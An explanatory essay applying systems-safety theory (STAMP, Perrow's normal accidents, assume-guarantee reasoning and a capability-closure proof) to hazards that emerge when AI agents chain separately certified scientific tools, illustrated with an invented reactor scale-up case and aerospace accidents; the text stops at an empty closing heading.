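# Emergent hazards in AI-assembled scientific tool pipelines: what systems-safety theory says

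## What is a hazard, and what is an assembled scientific pipeline?

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how whole systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants or hospitals, cause harm and how to design them to prevent it. It took shape after the Second World War, when engineers began to build missile and early-warning systems too complex to understand one part at a time. Its central claim is that interactions between parts can cause harm even when every part works as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used that claim as the basis for an accident model called STAMP, and then used STAMP as the basis for a hazard analysis method called STPA.

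Scientists have recently begun using AI agents to connect scientific tools, a kind of system that the founders of systems safety did not have in mind. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, chooses each step and carries it out by calling other software. Given a research task, an agent may look up a protein in a database, pass the result to a prediction program, and send the prediction to a laboratory instrument. Different people made the database, the program and the instrument, and nobody designed the chain. Such a chain is an assembled pipeline, and the agent or person that connects the tools is its assembler. Whether approval of each tool is good evidence that the chain is safe depends on what "safe" means, and safety engineers use that word more narrowly than most people do.

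### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses. A loss damages something stakeholders value in a way they will not accept. Examples include death, injury, wrecked equipment, pollution, leaked information and a failed mission. In a laboratory, losses might include a burned technician, a destroyed room, or a false result that someone acts on.

A hazard is a state of a system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A system is a set of parts that act together towards some goal. The analyst decides where the system ends, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers can control. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether people die after a release of radioactive material depends on the wind and the distance to the closest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. They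 do control the release, so the release is the hazard, even if the wind that day keeps it from harming anyone.

A state that can lead to an accident is not a hazard if the system must enter it to do its job. An aircraft in flight can crash, but aircraft are meant to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, while "aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is. A broken part is not a hazard either. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" among the common mistakes of beginners because it names one possible cause and leaves out the state that it causes. The distinction matters because an analyst who starts from a list of things that could break will find only the accidents that broken things cause.

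Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, a rule that the whole system must obey, such as "aircraft must keep the minimum separation."

### Why reliable is not the same as safe

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) distinguishes safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, and a failure is its inability to meet them. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned events that cause an unacceptable loss. An accident can happen without a failure. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, since nobody specified brakes that could stop a car in that distance. A system can therefore meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification overlooked something.

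Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington state in which a reliable device caused a loss. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Car ferries serve the islands there, and a car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off. The devices disabled the cars as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until the operators could find enough tow trucks. The loss was of transport rather than life, but it still counts as a loss under the Handbook's definition. A more reliable device would not have prevented it, because no part of any car had failed.

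The old railway semaphore shows the reverse. A cable moved the signal arm, and because cables break, the designers weighted the arm so that it would drop to the stop position if the cable broke. A line with bad cables would run late, and passengers would rightly call its signals unreliable, but its trains would stop safely when the signals failed.

Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the interacting whole and cannot be determined from any part alone. *Engineering a Safer World* uses a valve as an example. An engineer can measure on a bench how often the valve opens when it should, but cannot determine there whether it is safe. Its safety is defined only for particular surroundings, because it depends on what flows through the valve and what the rest of the plant is doing when it opens. Leveson acknowledges that this contrast is somewhat simplified, since heat or magnetic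 interference can also change a valve's reliability, but an engineer can still measure its basic reliability in isolation.

An emergent property, in the sense used here, can still be explained. Leveson's other example is the shape of an apple, which biologists can eventually explain by its cells, although no single cell has that shape. Likewise, an investigator can usually explain an accident afterwards from the parts and their connections, often with very simple arithmetic. To foresee an accident, someone has to look at the parts together, and an assembled pipeline makes that step easy to skip.

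### How an agent chains tools together

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to act. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications with outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With its July 2026 release, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

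The application requests a list of tools from each connected server. Each entry in the list contains a tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally lists the tool's inputs and their types, such as number, text, or yes/no. An entry may also contain a schema for the outputs. The application adds these entries to the model's input. The model then writes a call that names a tool and gives a value for each input. Software checks that the values have the right types, runs the tool, and returns either a result or an error message. The model uses this response to write the next call, and continues until it determines that the task is done.

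The Model Context Protocol documentation calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model finds and invokes the tools. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of the interface to each application. Some tools carry notes about their behaviour, which an application must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Very little besides the model connects the steps in such a chain, and most of the time the pipeline as a whole exists only in the model's working text. Under the current version of MCP, a server does not keep a session open between calls. If a tool has to connect two calls, it returns an identifier, which the model copies into the second call.

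The types specify what kind of value may pass from one tool to another, but not what the value means. Leveson and Thomas describe an aviation example from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which one aircraft system sends another a yes-or-no signal called "flaps extended". A yes could mean that the wing flaps have reached their first extended position, that they have left the retracted position, or only that the pilot has moved the lever. The flaps may take five to ten seconds to travel, and during that time the three definitions give different answers. If the hydraulics have failed, the lever can be at "extended" while the flaps have not moved. Each of these signals is still a valid yes or no. A written description could remove the ambiguity if its author foresaw who would use the signal and for what.

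### ToolUniverse and the number of possible chains

The largest example in the sources on scientific agents is ToolUniverse, a platform from a group at Harvard Medical School. An earlier edition of its documentation, Zitnik Lab's *Democratizing AI Scientists for Science*, listed over 600 scientific resources. The current version of *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 2,700 tools as of July 2026. The collection includes databases, simulators, machine-learning models, other agents and laboratory equipment. An agent calls all of them in the same format, so the model's request to a robot looks much like its request to a library catalogue.

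An agent with thousands of tools available first has to find the right one. A search module ranks the tools by keyword, by how closely each description matches the request in meaning, or by having a language model read a set of candidates. A second module checks the inputs and runs the chosen tool. A third can combine tools into larger workflows by feeding one tool's output into the next, sending one query to several tools at once, or looping until the model accepts the results.

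Gao and colleagues trace a case in which an agent considered whether blocking a certain gene might treat cancer. The agent converted the gene's name into a database identifier and used it to retrieve 464 associations with disease. These were a reason for caution, because people who lack a working copy of the gene are prone to cancer. The agent then consulted a screen of 1,258 cancer cell lines and found that 94 depended on the gene, concentrated in a few types of tumour. Next it looked up protein structures, the literature, and a compound known to block the gene's product. A prediction tool gave that compound a score of 0.99 for liver injury. The agent ran five close chemical relatives through the same tool, and all scored about the same. It concluded that the compound was a laboratory probe and not a drug candidate. The work is competent, and the arrangement is new in that the agent refined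 its question as the evidence came in, so nobody could have written down the full sequence of tool calls beforehand.

Designers of a pipeline who know which tools will be combined, in what order and for what purpose, can test the combination against a known answer before anyone relies on it, whereas an assembled pipeline usually runs for the first time when somebody already wants its result. ToolUniverse includes more than 130 ready-made workflows, which it calls research skills, that come closer to the traditional, designed pattern. One of them compares gene activity in treated and untreated cells. Its makers fixed the task and the main steps in advance, then ran the full workflow on public data from an experiment with a steroid drug. It found 4,028 genes whose activity had changed, and among them it recovered the known response to steroids.

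Testing every combination in advance is infeasible. A set of 2,700 tools allows about 7.3 million ordered pairs and nearly 20 billion ordered chains of three different tools. The vast majority would make no sense, and a competent agent would never build them. But even if only one three-tool chain in a million were useful, that would leave about 20,000 to examine, not counting longer chains or variations in the quantities passed between tools.

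ToolUniverse runs automated tests on each candidate tool with typical and extreme inputs, and then a human expert reviews it. The reviewer confirms that a tool wrapping an official database returns the same records as the original, and that a tool based on a published method reproduces the published behaviour on reference inputs. Such approval is a component certificate (not a term Gao and colleagues use), meaning any documented approval of one tool, judged against that tool's own specification. Gao and colleagues also recommend human oversight of consequential actions, and they tested whole agents on 130 biology questions, where access to the tools raised accuracy for both agents they tried. Those tests measure how often the agent answers correctly, so an agent could score full marks and still send a robot an instruction that hurts someone.

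### An invented example: from 10 mL to 2 L

The following case is invented and simplified, but nothing in it is unusual. A chemist asks an agent to prepare 2 litres of a product, and the agent finds three tools.

An extractor reads published papers and returns recipes. It correctly copies every quantity from a recipe for a heat-producing reaction that was tested at 10 mL. A scaling tool then correctly multiplies every quantity by 200 to make 2 litres. A robotic reactor doses liquids accurately in volumes up to 2 litres, so the request is just within its range. All three tools have been correctly certified as components.

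A larger vessel is harder to cool because the mixture gives off heat throughout its volume but loses it through the vessel's wall. Doubling the vessel's height, width and depth lets it hold eight times as much liquid but gives it only four times the wall area, so each unit of wall has to carry away twice as much heat.

Call the cooling margin M: the rate at which the vessel can remove heat, divided by the rate at which the reaction releases it. As long as M is above 1, the vessel can keep up. For vessels of the same shape, the surface grows as the volume V to the power 2/3, which gives

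M ∝ V^(2/3) / V = V^(−1/3).

The margin is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume. If it was a comfortable 5 in the original experiment, a 200-fold increase in volume divides it by about 5.85, leaving about 0.85.

| Volume | Scale-up | Cooling margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mL | 1 | 5.00 |
| 100 mL | 10 | 2.32 |
| 1 L | 100 | 1.08 |
| 1.25 L | 125 | 1.00 |
| 2 L | 200 | 0.85 |

At 2 litres the vessel can remove only 85 per cent of the heat the reaction releases. The rest stays in the liquid, and the reactor overheats. The overheating would probably be worse than the table shows, because most reactions run faster when they are hotter. The table assumes that the reaction releases heat at a constant rate per millilitre and that the wall transfers heat equally well at every vessel size.

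In the Handbook's terms, the hazard is a reactor whose contents release heat faster than the vessel can remove it. If the laboratory is empty and the vessel holds, the only loss may be a spoiled batch, but if someone is at the bench, they may be injured. The safety constraint is that M must stay above 1.

The scaling tool multiplies quantities, as its specification says it should. Multiplication is correct for a salt solution, or for any other mixture that stays cold, and the tool's inputs don't include the vessel or the heat of reaction. The extractor reported what the paper contained, and there was no reason for a paper about a 10 mL reaction to mention cooling. The reactor's specification covers the accuracy of its dosing. A careful manufacturer would add a temperature cut-out, which the example leaves out, and a careful chemist would have asked about heat before scaling anything up 200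 times. Either precaution would have worked because it would have taken account of the recipe, the volume and the vessel together, which none of the three certificates required.

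## How can a system cause harm when every part works as specified?

Nothing broke in the overheated reactor, so it does not fit the oldest way of explaining accidents, which treats each one as the end of a chain of failures. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, places several well-known models in this group, including Herbert Heinrich's row of falling dominoes and James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when the holes in successive layers of defence line up. She illustrates the chain with a tank explosion in which moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments hit someone nearby.

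A chain of events shows engineers where to intervene. They can dry the air, use stainless steel, lower the pressure or keep people away, any of which may prevent an injury. They can also use the chain to estimate risk. If 1 tank in 100 corrodes badly, 1 in 10 of those bursts, and someone is nearby 1 time in 10, the chance of an injury is 1 in 10,000 per tank, assuming the three events are independent. Probabilistic risk assessment is an elaborate version of this calculation.

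In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson objects that most such assessments include only random hardware failures, assume that the failures are independent, and leave out accidents caused by interactions among parts that have not failed. If the reactor's three tools had no chance of failing, such an assessment would put the chance of an accident at zero, even though the reactor would overheat every time.

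### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens when the system's behaviour violates a safety constraint that no person or component enforced. The cause can be a physical failure, such as a corroded tank that no longer contains the pressure, but it can also be a missing rule, a late command, or two sensible commands that conflict.

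In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes a complex system as a hierarchy in which each level enforces limits on the level below. A regulator sets limits for a company, the company's managers set limits for its engineers and operators, and the operators set limits for the machines. Information about how well the limits work has to travel back up. After finding the faulty part, an investigator who uses STAMP therefore also asks why the levels above didn't stop the fault.

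The third element is the controller's model of the process. A controller is anything that steers a process, whether a person, a program or an organisation. It compares the state of the process with its goals, sends a command, and gets the result from sensors. Between readings, it relies on its model alone. A pilot's model is a set of beliefs about the aircraft, while a thermostat's may be a single stored temperature.

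According to Leveson's column, a wrong model is the most common cause of accidents in which a controller acts unsafely. A pilot who believes that the aircraft is flying normally will not try to recover from a stall. A program that wrongly detects a stall will try to correct it, which is roughly what happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In both cases the controller's response would have been right for a different state of the aircraft.

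In an assembled pipeline, the agent is a controller, and its working text is its model of the process it controls. Each tool result in that text describes conditions at the time of the call. If the agent read a vessel's temperature twenty calls ago, that reading is still in the text, and it looks just like a new one unless a tool supplied a time with it.

### Two spacecraft and their specifications

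On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds after the ignition command for its main engine. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The project had taken this unit from Ariane 4 with its software almost unchanged.

One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On the earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 5 would share software with the earlier rockets.

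In flight, the routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not exceed that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after the ignition command.

The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor, so that a backup could take over. The backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

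The unit's supplier had followed the specification. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it, so the unit could pass every required test without anyone testing it on that trajectory. Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they judged those three to be physically limited or far from the limit and wanted to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent.

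The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software. The software worked as specified and would still have qualified for a component certificate, but the specification was wrong for Ariane 5.

Ariane 5 inherited two unstated assumptions from Ariane 4. The first was that horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range. The second was that any error would come from a random hardware fault, which would leave the backup working. The project had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units were considered fully qualified on their own. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

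The first assumption has a counterpart in scientific pipelines. A toxicity predictor built from data on small molecules might receive a much larger molecule and still return a score in its usual format. The diagnostic pattern also has a counterpart. If a temperature logger writes −999 when it has no reading, a tool that averages temperatures will include that value, because it is a valid number, unless the tool is configured to exclude it.

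Mars Polar Lander is a less certain case because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, set up a review board. The board had little doubt about the probable cause but could not rule out others (JPL, *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space*, 2000).

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if one sensor gave two positive readings in a row. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and in tests the jolt usually set off a false signal, with mean durations from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two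 positive readings in a row.

The software stored the result but did not use it until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. It then checked whether any sensors were stuck in the "on" position, and they passed because the jolt was over. Next it read the stored result, which still indicated a touchdown, and shut off the engines. JPL estimated that the lander was moving at about 13 metres per second at that moment. Falling 40 metres in Martian gravity would raise its speed to about 21.5 metres per second, or nearly 50 miles an hour.

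The software worked as specified in its own requirements, but it violated a requirement for the whole lander. That requirement prohibited use of the sensor data above 12 metres, a figure later changed to 40, and nobody copied it into the software requirements. The programmers might have satisfied it with a single line of code to reset the stored value.

Other people had the missing information. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, but the software team reviewed its code on 30 June without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year later the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing prevented the software from receiving the signals. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the leg deployment. An engineer testing the next lander discovered the fault after pressing a touchdown button too early, letting go, and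 seeing the engines shut down later anyway.

The missing line of code explains little by itself, so STAMP's levels of control are useful here. NASA had asked for a lander at about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder. A JPL team of about ten oversaw the contractor, whose staff often worked 60-hour weeks, and many technical areas had only one person. The board linked these conditions to a breakdown in communication between groups.

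The unstated assumption was that a stored touchdown signal described the present. An agent could easily make the same mistake. For example, it might query an instrument that is still warming up, get a false reading that a reaction has finished, and keep that reading in its working text. An hour later, it might confirm that the instrument is now working properly and order a robot to open the vessel based on the old reading.

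### A conflict between instructions, and a broken rule

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision threatens, the two TCAS units coordinate, so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. The timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives this sequence for the last 50 seconds:

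| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
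| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and both aircraft descended.

Investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator used FAA guidance, which gave priority to TCAS commands. If both crews had followed either rule, the aircraft would have been moving apart vertically. The designers of TCAS had assumed that crews would obey a command within five seconds, without asking a controller. But the manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

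The controller also had an outdated model. Nineteen seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, although the Boeing had started to leave that altitude about 15 seconds earlier. He also said it was to their right, when it was coming from the left.

Überlingen is a mixed case because much else went wrong that night. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists as immediate causes that air traffic control noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev descended against the TCAS command. The controller was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the telephone lines, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried three times to call him. These faults explain why his instruction came so late. But TCAS was the last defence against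 such a lapse, and explaining why it failed to prevent the collision requires the contradiction between the rules, which the BFU lists among the systemic causes.

A laboratory can have the same contradiction on a smaller scale. An agent detects that a reactor is warming up and pauses the flow of a reagent. A scheduling tool designed to restart stalled runs then resumes the flow. Both worked as specified, but no rule determines which has priority.

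Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost ten weeks before the Polar Lander, is the best known of the four accidents and the weakest example of one in which every part worked as specified. Ground software reported the small pushes from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigators read the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated each push by that factor. The spacecraft came in too low on 23 September 1999 and entered the Martian atmosphere instead of going into orbit.

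The Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software used the wrong units. In his *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told the House Science Committee that the project had specified metric units. The software violated that specification, so this was not a mismatch between two correct programs, and a test of the software's output against the specification should have caught the error.

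The Orbiter is also a difficult case for the claim in Leveson's column that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirement for metric units was correct. She could reply that the full set of requirements was incomplete because it did not ensure that anyone checked the units, but by that standard almost any accident would show that the requirements were incomplete. It seems safer to say that wrong or missing requirements cause many software accidents and implementation mistakes cause some.

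In an assembled pipeline, a unit error like the Orbiter's would often be a clearer example than the Orbiter itself of harm without a faulty part. If one tool returns a dose in milligrams and the next takes doses in micrograms, the second tool will give a thousandth of the intended amount. Both schemas may require only a number, so unless somebody specified a unit for the connection, both tools have worked as specified.

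### Are such accidents avoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the next, with little slack and few chances to stop or improvise.

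Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that operators cannot understand in time to stop. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Better management would not remove the problem, because complexity requires operators to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central, rehearsed plan. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding more interactions. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

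The four accidents give his point about safety devices some support. TCAS was a safety device, and Ariane's automatic shutdown was meant to protect the flight from a faulty unit. The Polar Lander's software began reading its sensors early to avoid the sudden changes in processor load that had caused trouble on previous missions, and the early readings picked up the false touchdown.

In reply to Perrow, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson and three colleagues, 2009) argued that he took complexity and coupling too much as given and treated redundancy as the engineer's main defence. Redundancy helps when parts fail at random, but it did not help Ariane 5, where two identical units made the same error within a twentieth of a second of each other. Designers can also remove an interaction, add slack, or make the state of the process easier to see. The Ariane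 5 Inquiry Board's first recommendation, to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, was of this kind.

Each of the four accidents had a simple remedy, which supports Leveson's view. A defender of Perrow could reply that remedies are easy to find once the accident has happened. For example, after losing the Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the Polar Lander might fail. Before the landing, they identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they accepted the contractor's description of the software and testing and did not investigate further.

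The accident may still have been avoidable, because the experts had found the right hazard and a test with a brief false signal would have exposed the fault. Leveson's reply shows that designers can prevent a dangerous interaction once they have identified it and checked their remedy. It doesn't show that they will identify every such interaction, so Perrow's argument still has some force against anyone who claims they will. Leveson and Perrow also differ over what needs explaining. Perrow's normal accidents begin with several small failures, whereas the reactor accident required none.

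### How tightly coupled is an agent's pipeline?

By Perrow's measures, a pipeline that only handles data is complex but loosely coupled, because a database record can wait a week, and if one tool is unavailable, the agent can often use another, repeat a step or change the order. Perrow put universities and research firms in the same category. He did not expect normal accidents there, because people in loosely coupled systems usually have time to notice a problem and recover.

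An agent can use up that time without any technical need to. It may pass a result from one tool to the next within seconds, possibly before anyone has looked at the intermediate values. The slack prevents an accident only if a person or a program uses it to check something, so the MCP documentation's recommendation that a person should always be able to refuse a call is weaker than it sounds. The Tupolev's crew could have refused the controller's instruction at any time in the 36 seconds after the TCAS command.

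Coupling becomes much tighter when the pipeline reaches a physical process. In the reactor example, the extractor and the scaling tool could have waited indefinitely for a chemist to look at the recipe. Once the robot has mixed 2 litres of reagents, the reaction continues even if the agent pauses. A designer who follows Leveson's advice would put the pause before the mixing, when an hour's delay does little harm, and would have the robot add the last reagent slowly enough that stopping the flow also stops most of the heat production.

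## Why do certificates for separate tools not add up to one for the pipeline?

A chemist who pauses before the mixing to ask whether the run is safe would naturally rely on the evidence closest to hand, the three component certificates, because engineers routinely predict what a system will do from what its parts do. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011), a computer scientist at SRI International, observes that this works well for properties that only need to hold most of the time, such as a laptop rarely freezing, but less well for those that must always hold, such as a laptop never catching fire. When a property that must always hold fails, investigators generally find that parts of the system interacted in a way nobody expected. Rushby gives this as the reason the FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines but not their components.

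An unexpected interaction may use a pathway that nobody knew existed. For example, two tools on the same computer might both keep their working data in a file called "results.csv", so either can overwrite the other's numbers even though nobody connected them. A pathway that the designers intended may also carry something unexpected. In the reactor accident, the recipe reached the robot in the correct format and by the route the agent had chosen, but it described a mixture that the vessel could not cool. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the risks of agents in general come less from single tool calls than from the way tools and data flows combine.

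An engineer can block unintended pathways without knowing much about what the parts do, but for an intended pathway, someone has to show that each part can safely receive whatever the previous part sends.

### Matching assumptions with guarantees

The established way to show this is assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves what a part delivers on stated assumptions about its surroundings, then shows that the other parts meet those assumptions. For two parts that depend on each other, the rule is:

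- Part A delivers property p if its surroundings deliver property q.
- Part B delivers q if its surroundings deliver p.
- Therefore A and B, connected to each other, deliver both p and q.

The rule is attractive because different people can prove its first two lines separately, without a model of the whole system. Rushby adds that the conclusion follows only under certain technical conditions, which are needed because the rule is circular. If two drivers at a junction each promise to go as soon as the other goes, both can keep their promises without ever moving. One way to break the circle is to prove that each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other part has kept its own. Then neither part can be the first to fail, so neither ever fails.

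The reactor pipeline has no such circle, since the recipe only travels forwards, but its assumptions and guarantees don't meet. The reactor's temperature stays under control if the cooling margin M of whatever it mixes is above 1. The scaling tool guarantees only that every quantity it returns is 200 times the quantity it received. To find out what else the chain needs, an engineer can work backwards. Scaling a recipe by a factor s divides the margin by the cube root of s, so if M₀ is the margin in the original experiment, the requirement is

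M₀ / s^(1/3) > 1, or M₀ > s^(1/3).

For s = 200, the original margin has to be above about 5.85. The extractor would have to guarantee this, but it guarantees only that it copies what the paper contains. So no tool in the chain guarantees the property that the last one needs. If the original flask had a margin of 6 instead of 5, the same pipeline would have been safe, and its certificates would have been the same.

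Rushby sees this as the main practical difficulty with the method. People who make parts for general use don't know what the others are making, so it would take "good fortune or unusual prescience" for their assumptions and guarantees to fit together. The maker of a scaling tool would have to consider not only heat but also that a large vessel takes longer to stir, releases gas more slowly, and may not let light reach its middle, because any of these might matter in a reaction someone uses the tool for. Some assumptions are also hard to notice because they have always been true, as when horizontal velocity stayed within the limit on every Ariane 4 flight. Even when both makers write their assumptions down, they may use terms differently, as the three meanings of "flaps extended" showed.

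Rushby describes his colleague Shankar's approach, which requires less foresight. The maker of part A describes an ideal partner and proves that A works with it. Whoever later connects A to a real part B has to show that B behaves as the ideal partner would. The reactor's manufacturer, without having heard of the scaling tool, could describe an ideal supplier of recipes that never sends a mixture with a margin of 1 or less. An assembler who compared the extractor and the scaling tool with that description would find that they don't satisfy it before the robot mixed anything. The manufacturer still has to think of heat, but no longer has to guess which tools the robot will work with.

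### A proof with three capabilities

Mismatched assumptions explain how a particular pipeline goes wrong. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, argues more generally that parts correctly judged safe on their own can be unsafe when combined.

In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as searching a database or booking a flight. Rules define which capabilities produce others, and a rule fires only when all of its inputs are present. In his example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, and no two of them are enough.

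The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. The calculation starts with A, fires every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Someone must also specify a forbidden set F, the outcomes the system must never reach. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F.

The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof uses two ordinary capabilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden capability, f, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f:

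- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. This set is safe, because the rule lacks u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. This set is safe, because the rule lacks u₁.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. This set is unsafe, because the rule fires.

The failure needs a rule with more than one input. Suppose that every rule had only one. Then it would be possible to trace any reachable capability back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability, which would belong to either A or B. It follows that

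cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

so if neither closure contains anything forbidden, their union doesn't either. (Spera states this only for closures that don't overlap, but the argument works without that restriction.) When a rule has two inputs, the trail can fork, with one branch leading back to A and the other to B. This matters for anyone who checks a pipeline by drawing an arrow from each tool to every tool it can feed. Such a diagram will miss the danger unless it also marks the arrows that work only in combination.

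Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians call a rule of the form "if p and q, then r" a Horn clause, and they worked out how to calculate the consequences of such rules in the 1970s. Security specialists have known for decades that two harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the framework into Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, and describes the connection with Horn clauses as classical. The simplicity is an advantage here because anyone can check the proof in a minute, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that safe parts make a safe whole.

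### Three tools that are safe in pairs

The reactor pipeline needs three capabilities to cause harm, and each comes from a different tool. The extractor supplies a recipe for a heat-producing reaction, the scaling tool can scale it up 200 times, and the reactor can mix 2 litres.

| Tools available | What the system can do | Can the reactor overheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor and scaling tool | Write a 2-litre recipe that nobody mixes | No |
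| Extractor and reactor | Run the reaction at 10 mL, with a cooling margin of 5 | No |
| Scaling tool and reactor | Scale and mix, but without a recipe for this reaction | No |
| All three | Run the reaction at 2 litres, with a cooling margin of 0.85 | Yes |

Someone who tested every pair of tools would approve all three pairs. Testing every set of three would catch this hazard, but that is infeasible for a collection as large as ToolUniverse and would still miss a hazard that needs four tools. The table also holds only if the extractor is the sole source of the recipe. If the chemist types it in by hand, the scaling tool and the reactor are enough to create the hazard, so an analyst also has to include what the user supplies.

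Spera calls an unsafe set of capabilities minimal if removing any one of them would make the set safe. The three capabilities in the example form such a set. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so an assembler with a complete list of minimal unsafe sets could check a proposed pipeline by seeing whether it contains any of them.

The list of minimal unsafe sets can be impractically long, however. Suppose a harmful outcome takes twenty steps and the agent can choose between two interchangeable tools for each. Each combination of tools is a different minimal unsafe set, so this one outcome has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. Large collections often contain several tools for the same purpose, so the example is only somewhat unrealistic.

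Spera also claims that deciding whether even one given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim. This looks wrong, because one can check a set of ten capabilities by calculating the closure of the full set and then the closure of the set with each member left out in turn. Spera's own algorithm calculates each of these eleven closures in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list.

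His proof starts from a problem about groups of objects. The problem is to decide whether a given selection includes something from every group but would miss at least one group if any member were removed. This is just as quick to check. Producing the full list is hard, but an assembler approving one pipeline doesn't need it, because a single closure shows whether that pipeline can reach anything forbidden.

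### What the framework needs and where it fails

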